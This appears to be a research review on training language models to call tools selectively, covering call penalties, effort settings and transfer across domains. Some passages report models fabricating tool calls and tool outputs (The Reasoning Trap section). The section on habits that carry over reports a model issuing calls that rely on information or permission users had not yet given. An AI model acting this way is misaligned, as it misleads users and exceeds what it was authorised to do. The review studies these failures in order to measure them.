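| Method and test | Change in calls | Change in accuracy | What was held constant |
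|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 off per search, Qwen2.5-3B, seven factual sets | 1.64 → 0.77 | −4.9 points | Starting model and test questions |
| OTC-PO with PPO, 3 billion weights, Natural Questions | 1.74 → 1.01 | −4.8 points | Model and data, but not the prompt |
| OTC-PO with GRPO, 7 billion weights, Natural Questions | 1.70 → 0.99 | +4.5 points | Model and data, but not the prompt |
| 0.05 off per call, 7 billion weights, mathematics | 5.1 → 1.7 | −1.1 points | Tests only; the penalized model had extra training in larger groups |
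| K-DPO, Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2.2 → 1.6 | +3.5 points | Tests only; compares before and after training |
| HDPO, efficiency weight 0 against 0.15 | Not reported | +2.3 points | Everything but the weight |
| EAPO without and with its efficiency terms, HotpotQA | 3.49 → 1.99 | +2.9 points of F1 | Everything but those terms |
| CARL against Search-R1 with PPO, 7 billion weights, answerable questions | Called on 82.6% → 38.6% | +9.8 points | Model and data, but not the critic, summaries or tool interface |
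| Probe&Prefill, six models | 38% fewer | −1.7 points | The weights and the tasks |

Both OTC-PO models cut their searches by 42%, but accuracy fell by almost five points in one and rose by almost five in the other. The models differ in size and training algorithm, so the penalty on tool calls can't explain the gap on its own.

EAPO's comparison is the cleanest one that reports both accuracy and tool calls, and it shows no trade-off. Without EAPO's efficiency terms, the model searched 3.49 times on questions that link two facts, so it had many unnecessary searches to cut. The 3-billion-weight model trained with a 0.05 penalty per search started at 1.64 searches, so it had far fewer to cut. These results fit a frontier between tool use and accuracy, but two comparisons can't establish one.

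Comparing a new model with a published score is even less reliable. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that tool-calling scores can shift substantially with the random seed, the system prompt, and how the test passes earlier turns back to the model. A gain of one or two points over another team's score may reflect any of these differences.

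Comparisons between different models are even weaker evidence about selectivity. Among the 27 recent models that Liu, Tan and colleagues ran on long tasks, the stronger model in a family usually made fewer calls. On 105 tasks that both solved, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 16.4 calls and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 36.0. Argon may waste fewer calls, or it may get more out of each one, and the comparison can't separate the two.

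### One model with two prices

Most methods fix the trade-off between tool calls and accuracy during training, so a developer who wants a different one has to train again. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with two settings for this trade-off, which the user selects by adding a low or high effort tag to the prompt.

Before training, a judge model reads a successful attempt at each task and reduces it to the essential steps. The number of steps becomes the task's budget, which is between three and five calls. The judge also lists the two or three pieces of evidence that those steps uncover. During training, each attempt gets a low tag, a high tag or no tag, and earns

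reward = value × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)))

The value is 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer earns a small credit for the evidence the attempt found, always less than any correct answer earns. The penalty u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the evidence that the attempt missed. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two calls. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The constant γ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and is 1.5 with the low tag, 1 with no tag and 0.67 with the high tag.

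For a task with a budget of four, a correct attempt that finds all the evidence earns:

| Calls | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

If the model has an 80% chance of being right after four calls, a fifth call is worth making only if it raises that chance to at least 97% at low effort, or 87% at high effort. These figures ignore the credit for wrong answers.

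The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights on 300 tasks and tested them on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that can require web searches, files and code. They also trained models with a version of OTC-PO for comparison. The table gives the success rate on GAIA's 165 validation questions, averaged over three runs, with tool calls per question in brackets.

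| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 27.5% (8.27) | 28.1% (4.14) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| 9 billion weights | 40.2% (8.26) | 40.6% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
| 27 billion weights | 51.3% (10.66) | 52.1% (5.57) | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

In five of the six CARE-PO results, the trained model succeeds more often and makes fewer tool calls than the untrained model. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort keeps its success rate while making 59% fewer calls.

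The untrained models were far from the best trade-off between accuracy and number of calls. The 9-billion-parameter model hit the 20-call limit on 15.6% of its attempts and answered almost all of those wrongly, often after repeating the same call. Ending such attempts earlier accounts for over half of the calls saved at low effort. A judge model classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary, so the training also cut some useful calls.

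On GAIA, high effort raises the success rate only for the 9-billion-weight model, which gains four points with one extra call. At high effort, the smallest model makes 2.6 more calls with no gain, and the largest makes more calls and does worse.

The researchers also tested whether the effort tags affect the model when the tool-call penalty γ is the same for every tag. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 39.2% with an average of 4.07 calls at low effort, and 40.6% with 4.91 calls at high effort. The tag's wording alone therefore changes how often the model calls tools, but high effort raised the score less than it did when γ varied by tag. Giving the untrained model the low-effort tag reduced its average number of calls by 1.25 and its score by 3.2 points.

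### Where the savings ran out

Ye and colleagues then tested the models on four sets of factual questions that they hadn't used for training or for the main test: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, which has 125 questions. The questions require linking facts, but most need only two, so there are few unnecessary tool calls to remove.

- At 27 billion weights, neither setting differed significantly from the untrained model. On 2WikiMultihopQA, low effort scored about 81% with 2.44 calls, against about 80% with 6.78 before training.
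- At 4 billion weights, neither setting did significantly worse, and high effort did significantly better on three of the four sets.
- At 9 billion weights, both settings lost accuracy on all four sets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, success fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and 63.2% at low effort.

The 9-billion-parameter model cut its tool calls the most. At low effort it made 23% as many as the untrained model, compared with 35% for the largest model and 48% for the smallest. On Bamboogle it averaged half a call per question, and its success rate fell by at least 17 points, to 43%. It seems to have learned to call tools less in general, which hurt it on short questions but not on GAIA, where attempts were long and wasteful. At this size, OTC-PO had the better combination of success and calls on all four sets, so the fixed budgets aren't always an advantage.

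With OTC-PO, a model with 27 billion weights made only 0.01 tool calls per attempt after 300 training steps, and it again stopped calling tools in a longer run. The researchers had to test a version saved before the collapse. With CARE-PO, calls stayed well above zero at every model size. CARE-PO adds the known successful attempt to each group that GRPO compares, so training still favours an attempt that used tools when most of the model's own attempts fail.

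These results come from one family of models, and a small loss in accuracy may not be statistically significant, especially on a test set as small as Bamboogle. The results do show that a model can call fewer tools with no apparent loss of accuracy on one test but lose accuracy on another.

### Success can rise along with pointless calls

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better judgement about tools. Yin, Sha and colleagues tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) with requests that depend on 296 different tools, such as a request for the current time in a particular town. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, so the right response was always to say that it couldn't do the task. A judge model counted the responses in which the tested model invented a tool, made up a tool's output or misused the irrelevant one.

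The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with ReCall, a GRPO method that makes the model reason before it calls tools. Its average reward on held-out tasks doubled, from 0.22 to 0.45, and its score on multi-turn conversations in the Berkeley benchmark rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. The invented and misused tools also increased:

| Model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
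| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training on GSM8K alone, without tools, also raised both error rates, so the cause can't only be that the model had practised calling tools too much. Other ways of adding reasoning varied widely in effect. Switching on written-out reasoning raised misuse of the irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8% in Qwen3-8B, but from 46.6% to 50.7% in Qwen3-32B, a rise of about 12 requests.

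Yin and colleagues conclude that these errors are associated more with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison between training with and without reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the model that didn't reason first also learned much less, with its reward rising only to 0.28. The errors may depend on how much training changed the model, whether or not it reasoned first.

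The preference training paired honest refusals with invented calls, and correct calls with needless refusals to keep the model from refusing everything. It removed a large part of the errors but also about a quarter of the reward. The resulting model still made more errors and earned a higher reward than the original Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper's claim that reducing these errors "unavoidably" makes the model less useful is too strong, because it rests on one model and one set of preference pairs. Ross and colleagues used preference pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model to refrain from calling tools far more often without making fewer correct calls. Their model may have had less to unlearn because it hadn't just gone through reinforcement learning on tool tasks.

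### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A tool call can raise accuracy and still make the response worse. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) collects 1,679 competition mathematics problems on which Python code helps but can't supply the whole solution. In a typical failure, the model searches thousands of cases by computer and presents the smallest value it finds as the minimum, without proving that no other case is smaller.

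The researchers ran seven models, now superseded, on 1,000 of the problems with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 then compared pairs of solutions and picked the one with fewer errors in its logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra. They included only solutions with correct final answers, so that the comparison measured only the reasoning.

| Model | Final answers correct: without → with code | Comparisons won by the solution without code |
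|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 41.3% |

Using a code interpreter raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and by as much as 19.3 for o4-mini. For five of the seven models, the judge preferred the reasoning without code. It more often preferred the reasoning with code for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained the most accuracy from the interpreter. The share of steps in the reference solution that the model left out rose for all seven models, by 2.6 points on average, though this measure can penalize a valid solution that takes a different route.

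The gap generally widened as models made more calls. The calls may not be the cause, because harder problems probably prompt more calls and also have solutions that are harder to write out. The researchers read 70 of the most suspicious solutions, ten from each model, and found that code had replaced reasoning in 54.3% of them. The problem is real, but we can't infer much from this sample about how common it is among ordinary solutions.

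An attempt to fix this by prompting led to the same trade-off. When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results only as hints, its solutions won 52.7% of comparisons against its ordinary solutions with code, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. After preference training on pairs with the same results and different reasoning, its solutions won 58.2% of comparisons and its accuracy was 27.6%. GPT-4.1 therefore hadn't reached the limit of the trade-off between accuracy and reasoning, since better training improved both. However, a scoring model that checks each step rated the trained solutions lower than before, 83.3% against 85.9%, so reasoning didn't improve on every measure.

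Whether this matters depends on what the user wants. Having a program find a number by search is fine for an engineer who needs only the number, but not for a student who needs a proof.

### Who decides what a call is worth?

Every method that penalizes tool calls sets how much an avoided call is worth relative to a correct answer, and researchers have chosen very different values. Zeng and colleagues set the penalty for a call at 2.5% of the value of a correct answer, while the PPO version of OTC-PO sets it at 13% for a first call. Ye and colleagues score models by multiplying the success rate by the unused share of the 20-call limit. Near their 9-billion-parameter model's low-effort result, avoiding one call raises that score as much as 2.4 more percentage points of success.

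In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi used human judgments to estimate how much extra tool calls and messages should lower a model's score. Their test has 24 models book rides for simulated users in 58 tasks. Annotators read pairs of successful attempts at the same task and chose the more efficient one. From these choices, the researchers fitted a score that starts at 1 and shrinks with each tool call or message to the user beyond what human agents needed. Each extra call multiplies the score by 0.88, and each extra message multiplies it by 0.78. On a logarithmic scale, a message lowers the score twice as much as a call, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3.0 times.

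The score predicted 90.6% of people's choices on new tasks when the two attempts differed in messages. When they differed only in tool calls, it did no better than chance. In 22 such pairs, people preferred the attempt with fewer calls 11 times.

People weren't choosing at random, though. A second annotator relabelled 23 pairs of this kind and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them. They were apparently judging what the calls did. One model made five wrong searches for a McDonald's before using the destination the user had given, while an agent that checks travel times to several pickup points is doing something useful. A fixed penalty per call treats both the same. The annotators were company staff and interns who paid for neither the ride nor the computing, so their choices measure how good the service seemed but don't account for its cost.

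The number of calls is also a poor guide to what a task costs to run. On the routine tasks in Liu, Tan and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1 Terra made more calls per task than GPT-6 Astra but used fewer tokens (224,000 against 331,000). Terra made about two calls each time it generated text, so it reprocessed the conversation less often.

### Settings for current models

Commercial developers leave part of the decision about tool use to the customer. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max. Most Claude models default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. At lower levels, the model makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one call, with "some reduction in capability". The setting also shortens the model's reasoning, so comparing two effort levels doesn't isolate the effect of making fewer tool calls.

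Anthropic's advice suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain from extra effort by the high setting, and that the max setting often adds only a little more at greater cost. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check when an agent's prompt is long. FutureSearch, a company that ran its own tests on the older Claude Opus 4.6, found that at low effort the model effectively ignored its research instructions.

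Lower effort can also move work to the user. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Claude at lower effort tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to work something out. If Han and colleagues' annotators are typical, people would mind that extra message about twice as much as an extra tool call.

OpenAI offers a similar control in GPT-6. According to its guide, an application can raise the reasoning effort mid-conversation for difficult work and lower it for routine follow-ups. OpenAI recommends that customers moving to GPT-5.6 from an earlier model test both their existing setting and one level lower, since the newer model can often match the old quality with fewer tokens.

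In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Lance Martin (2026) says that many applications can cut costs without giving up performance. This is plausible for applications that are not already on the cost-performance frontier, but part of the saving doesn't come from selectivity. One of the three fixes is to reuse stored parts of the prompt, which makes each call cheaper but doesn't change whether the model should have made it. Another is to match the effort level to the task.

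Lowering a model's effort level makes it less likely to call tools in general, much as a larger penalty on tool calls does in training. The model still has to decide which questions need a tool. On a mixed batch of work, lower effort saves money on the easy questions but may reduce accuracy on the hard ones. Setting the level separately for each task avoids some of that loss, but only if the person or program setting it can tell which tasks are hard.

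## Does the judgement carry over from mathematics to science and other subjects?

Training on one subject can teach a model how to use a tool well, how often to call it, and when a call will help. Any of these can carry over to a new subject without the others. Accuracy after a call measures the model's skill with the tool, and the overall call rate measures its habit of calling. Its judgement shows in how much more often it calls the tool on questions where it needs it than on questions where it doesn't.

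Suppose a model has learned to run code whenever a question contains large numbers. Out of 100 mathematics questions, it needs the code interpreter for 60, and it calls it on 54 of those and on 4 of the other 40. Out of 100 chemistry questions, it needs the interpreter for only 20. Large numbers appear in half of the chemistry questions that need code and half of those that don't, so the model calls the interpreter on 10 of the 20 and on 40 of the other 80. Its overall call rate falls only from 58% to 50%, and its programs may be as good as before. But the gap between its call rate on questions that need the interpreter and its call rate on those that don't has fallen from 80 percentage points to zero.

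Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a change in how often a model calls tools. Two of the vision models that Hu and colleagues trained were almost equally accurate, although one called tools often and the other hardly ever.

### Why large numbers stop being a useful clue

Some models misjudge different tools in opposite directions, as Qwen3-8B did when it called a calculator too often and a search engine too rarely. Chemistry shows how the clues can change within a single subject. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded, a set of 29 tools that included Python, web search and programs that predict the properties of molecules. The table compares each model's accuracy without and with the tools:

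| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a molecule's structure code into its chemical name | 0% → 70% | 2% → 70% |
| Work out what to make a molecule from | 0% → 42% | 0% → 42% |
| College calculation questions | 60.7% → 60.1% | 60.7% → 65.9% |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5% → 71.0% | 76.7% → 70.0% |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5% → 33.8% | 52.3% → 45.9% |

On calculation questions, where large numbers would prompt a model to call a tool, the tools raised Claude's score by only five points and did not improve GPT-4o's. They helped most on questions written in structure codes, such as CCO for ethanol. A model that had learned from arithmetic when to call tools would have no reason to treat such a code as a sign that it needs help.

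Some of the differences are uncertain, because there were only 50 questions for each molecule task and 93 for GPQA. On the exam questions, though, the differences are in the same direction for both models. A chemist who examined the GPT-4o agent's 64 errors on the school and college questions attributed more than 90% of them to slips in reasoning, such as applying a fact wrongly or overlooking information in the question, which a better calculator would not have fixed.

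Calling tools in some sciences and not others wouldn't work either, because the benefit also depends on the model. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of multi-step scientific problems, tools raised Grok 4.1's success rate from 9.4% to 30.0% in life science but only from 31.0% to 32.4% in materials science. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less in life science (21.9% to 25.0%) than in materials science (13.5% to 27.0%). The percentages suggest that the test had only about 30 life-science questions and fewer than 40 in materials science, so a few answers could change the pattern.

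### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems alone, and tested them on other subjects without further training. Their method, TGRL, requires a fixed format for reasoning, tool calls and final answers. The reward adds a score for the answer (1 if correct, −1 if wrong) to a score for the format (1 if valid, 0 if it has minor faults, −1 if completely invalid).

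The TheoremQA test contains questions that require a known theorem, and WebInstruct covers many school and university subjects. The table also includes 500 problems from MATH, which covers mathematics, the subject used in training.

| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, no tools | 32.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| With the interpreter, before training | 28.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 18.0% |
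| With the interpreter, after training | 35.6% | 50.3% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| 32 billion weights, no tools | 38.6% | 48.2% | 68.5% | 43.1% |
| With the interpreter, before training | 35.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| With the interpreter, after training | 46.4% | 57.4% | 82.3% | 93.8% |

Before training, the interpreter lowered accuracy on every test. After training on mathematics, both models beat their tool-free scores on every test, so some ability carried over. The gain on GPQA was 3.2 points for the smaller model and 7.8 for the larger, much smaller than on MATH. Accuracy on WebInstruct was 82.3% in physics, 80.8% in biology and philosophy, and 79.2% in business, apparently for the larger model.

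It is harder to say which ability carried over. The table has no model trained on the same mathematics without an interpreter, so better reasoning could explain much of the improvement. Python is little help with most philosophy questions, yet the philosophy score matches the one for biology. Learning the format may also have mattered a lot. Without the two-part reward, the smaller model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, almost exactly what it had scored without tools before training. The larger untrained model also did worse than the smaller one on MATH, which suggests that the untrained models lost marks for how they presented their answers.

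The study gives no evidence that judgement carried over. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that the need for a tool is a signal that doesn't depend on the subject, and their stated training objective counts only questions where a tool is necessary. But the reward they used neither estimates need nor penalises calls. The average number of turns per attempt rose from 1.6 to 4 during training. Turns also rose in the other subjects after training, following the same trend as in mathematics, which the researchers take as a sign that patterns of tool use had transferred. The rise could instead reflect a habit of making more calls.

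Two other projects trained models to use Python on mathematics and then tested them on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on the benchmark from 42.1% to 60.9%. The model had barely learned to reason before this stage. It solved 3.3% of the 2024 AIME problems before and 80.6% afterwards, so learning to reason at length may explain most of the gain on science. The model's score on the Berkeley function-calling benchmark, which tests other tools, fell from 63.1% to 60.8%.

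In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), training on code-based mathematics hardly changed the science score of a model that was already a capable reasoner. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 66.3% on GPQA-Diamond before the training and 66.5% after. The share of questions it got right at least once in 16 attempts rose from 83.8% to 91.4%. But a model that guessed at random among four options would score 99% on that measure, so the rise may only mean that its answers varied more.

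All of these GPQA results report accuracy but not call counts, so they can't show whether the models ran code on the right science questions. Results for other training methods leave a similar gap. SMART's models made fewer calls on unseen tests, but sometimes made about one search per question, and CARL's gains on FinQA and MuSiQue came on questions that nearly always required a tool.

### Habits that follow a model into other tasks

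How often a model calls a tool can change sharply after training that has nothing to do with the tool. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model grades every token. The credit for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

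so training reinforces tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does. The student was a version of Qwen3-4B, and the researchers trained separate copies of it on different kinds of task. They then tested each copy on competition mathematics with a Python interpreter available:

| Training | Attempts with a tool call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 16.7% |
| Mathematics without tools | 14.4% | 38.0% |
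| Mathematics with the interpreter | 73.0% | 52.4% |
| A text-based game of household chores | 11.5% | 38.3% |

Training on mathematics without tools made the model much more accurate, and it almost stopped using the interpreter. Training on the household game had nearly the same effect, which is surprising because the model plays that game by making tool calls. Both copies had learned to work out more answers in words. Their low call rates are not evidence of good judgement, because the copy trained with the interpreter was 14 points more accurate than either of these copies.

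In another experiment, the researchers tried to preserve tool use while training on mathematics without tools. They used a different teacher and compared the probabilities it gave to tokens before and after its own reinforcement learning. For each attempt, they left out the 5% of tokens whose probability had fallen by the largest proportion. A student trained on all the tokens used the interpreter in 10.4% of attempts and got 37.7% right. A student trained with those tokens left out used it in 29.5% of attempts and got 36.5% right.

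The selective method therefore preserved more of the tool-calling habit without improving accuracy. Both students were right on 35% of attempts without a tool. On attempts with a tool, the student trained on all the tokens was right 58% of the time and the selectively trained student 39%. The extra calls seem to have gone to questions where the interpreter helped less, or where the student would have struggled anyway.

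Habits learned in one setting can also make a model much worse in another. After training on the household game, the student's success rate on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks with simulated users, fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. The model finds things out in the game by acting, but in customer service it often has to ask the customer and wait. In one case, it asked for the user's ID and, in the same turn, looked up an example ID that it had copied from the tool's description. Kong and colleagues found that 55.8% of its conversations included calls that relied on information or permission the user hadn't yet given, compared with 0.5% before training.

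Training with the Python interpreter raised success on τ²-bench from 41.5% to 51.0%, and on the household game from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model repeated failed actions less often and looked up more of the information that customer requests required. These tool-use skills seem to carry over more easily than the judgement of when not to use a tool.

### Comparing a call with no call at the same point

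*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that judgement can carry over. It studies "skills", reusable procedures that a model can call like a tool. Some skills return written advice, and others carry out a fixed series of actions. In 513 pairs of runs on the same tasks, access to skills turned failure into success 13.5% of the time, turned success into failure 8.4% of the time and made no clear difference in the rest. The harmful calls looked about as relevant to the task as the useful ones, so relevance was not enough to tell them apart.

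Their method, SelSkill, builds preference pairs from the same starting point:

1. The model attempts a task, and a program finds points where the model is unsure what to write next.
2. At such a point, the program makes one copy of the attempt call a skill and another copy skip it.
3. Both copies continue to the end of the task.
4. If only one succeeds, it becomes the preferred response. If both succeed, the shorter one does. If both fail, the researchers discard the pair.

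Preference training then applies only to the few turns after the split, so it focuses on the choice itself. The researchers also add ordinary pairs of complete attempts, one successful and one failed. Luck can still mislabel a pair. If a task has a 50% chance of success with or without the skill, half the time one copy will succeed and the other will fail, regardless of the skill.

They trained Qwen3-14B this way on the Berkeley benchmark. Its success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.2%, and it used 1.01 skills per task, up from 0.73. They then tested it without further training on PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure entities, with a Wikipedia search skill that it hadn't seen in training. The table shows how often the model was wrong without search, which is a rough measure of how much it needed search, and what changed after training.

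| How well known the entity is | Wrong without search | Questions searched: before → after | Accuracy with search allowed: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57.8% | 78% → 57% | 58.4% → 60.2% |
| Middling | 91.6% | 93% → 87% | 62.0% → 63.9% |
| Low | 90.4% | 94% → 87% | 62.7% → 64.5% |

The model cut its searches by 21 points for well-known entities and by only six or seven for the other two groups. In all three groups, it now searched about as often as it needed to. A general reluctance to search would have reduced searches by similar amounts in every group, so it can't fully explain this pattern. The training had included no questions of this kind.

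The figures don't show whether the model chose the right questions to search within each group, but a rough calculation suggests that it did better than chance. Accuracy on well-known entities rose to 60.2%. It would have fallen to about 54% if the untrained model had picked its searches there at random and the trained model had skipped more of them at random. The model may have skipped searches on questions it could already answer, or it may have become better at using what it found. A breakdown by the model's own record on each question would settle this.

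The evidence from Tau-bench, an earlier customer service test, is weaker. The trained model's average success rate was 41.4%, compared with 39.6% before training and 31.9% without skills. Its success rate stayed at 34.0% on airline tasks and rose from 45.2% to 48.7% on retail tasks. If the test had 115 retail tasks, which would fit those percentages, the whole gain is four tasks. Chen, Lin and colleagues reasonably describe the transfer as partial.

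### Choosing the right tool without learning to skip one

A model can also learn which tool suits a question, and this skill seems to carry over fairly well. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained Qwen3 models to pick the right tools from a catalogue of 1,419. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter version chose exactly the right set more often than the untrained model on four other catalogues. On one of them, Gorilla, it did so 29.9% of the time, against 8.0% before training. A much larger model, Llama-4-Maverick, did better on TaskBench, 80.6% against 72.8%, when prompted to search the catalogue in its own way. Every request in these tests requires a tool, so they don't measure whether a model can recognise when it needs none.

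Ordinary training may not organise what a model learns about tools in a way that helps it with new ones. *Toolcompass* (2026) examined a model's internal activity after GRPO training on AppWorld, a test built from simulated everyday apps. Calls clustered mainly by app rather than by function, so tools that did the same thing in different apps could look unrelated.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* reports a more hopeful result. It trained a vision model only on search tasks, then tested it on questions about images, with and without a zoom tool it had never used. Adding the zoom tool raised accuracy from 75.0% to 82.3% and reduced tool calls from 1.68 per question to 1.29. Skill with tools clearly carried over. It is less certain that judgement did, because the model could already answer three-quarters of the questions without zooming, and the average number of calls doesn't show which questions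 it zoomed in on.

*Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of genome questions, separates the choice of tool from the choice to call one at all. A selector with 7 billion weights reads a multiple-choice question about DNA sequences and picks any combination of four analysis tools, including none. The tools measure a sequence's composition, scan for sites where proteins bind, look for places where cells splice genes, and compare the sequence with labelled examples. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, then answers the question using the results.

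Four tools allow only 16 combinations, so the researchers tried every one on each of 2,002 training questions. This let them calculate the selector's average reward exactly, without the random samples that GRPO needs. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and each tool lowers the reward by 0.05. The table gives accuracy on three tests that the selector had not trained on, with tools used per question in brackets.

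| Tools used | GenomeQA | GenBench-X | BM4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
| All four | 49.4% | 59.0% | 53.3% |
| Chosen by a selector trained with GRPO | 45.5% (2.36) | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Chosen by the new selector | 52.6% (1.40) | 65.2% (1.58) | 54.8% (1.70) |

The new selector beat running every tool on all three tests, although the margin on BM4 was only 1.5 points. It also worked with four other answering models not used in its training. With Mistral-7B on GenomeQA, running every tool cut accuracy from 37.8% to 23.1%, while the selector raised it to 42.9%. On questions about binding sites, a type missing from its training data, the selector mostly chose the binding-site scanner, and accuracy was 61.6%, against 38.6% without tools.

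However, the selector had learned which tool to use but not when to use none. It chose no tool on only 0.2% of GenomeQA questions, although that choice would have earned the highest reward on 61.9%. The answering model was already right without tools on 39.3% of the questions, and no combination of tools could help on another 22.6%.

The selector's reluctance to skip tools is partly a sensible response to the small penalty for using them. Each tool's penalty of 0.05 is 2.5% of the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, while the most useful single tool raised accuracy on GenomeQA by about 8.5 points on average. The selector should therefore call that tool unless it can recognise the questions where it won't help. The 61.9% comes from checking every combination of tools against the answer key afterwards. When Liu, Ma and colleagues instead fine-tuned a selector to imitate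 the best combination for each training question, it chose no tool on 92.8% of GenomeQA questions and reached 42.2% accuracy.
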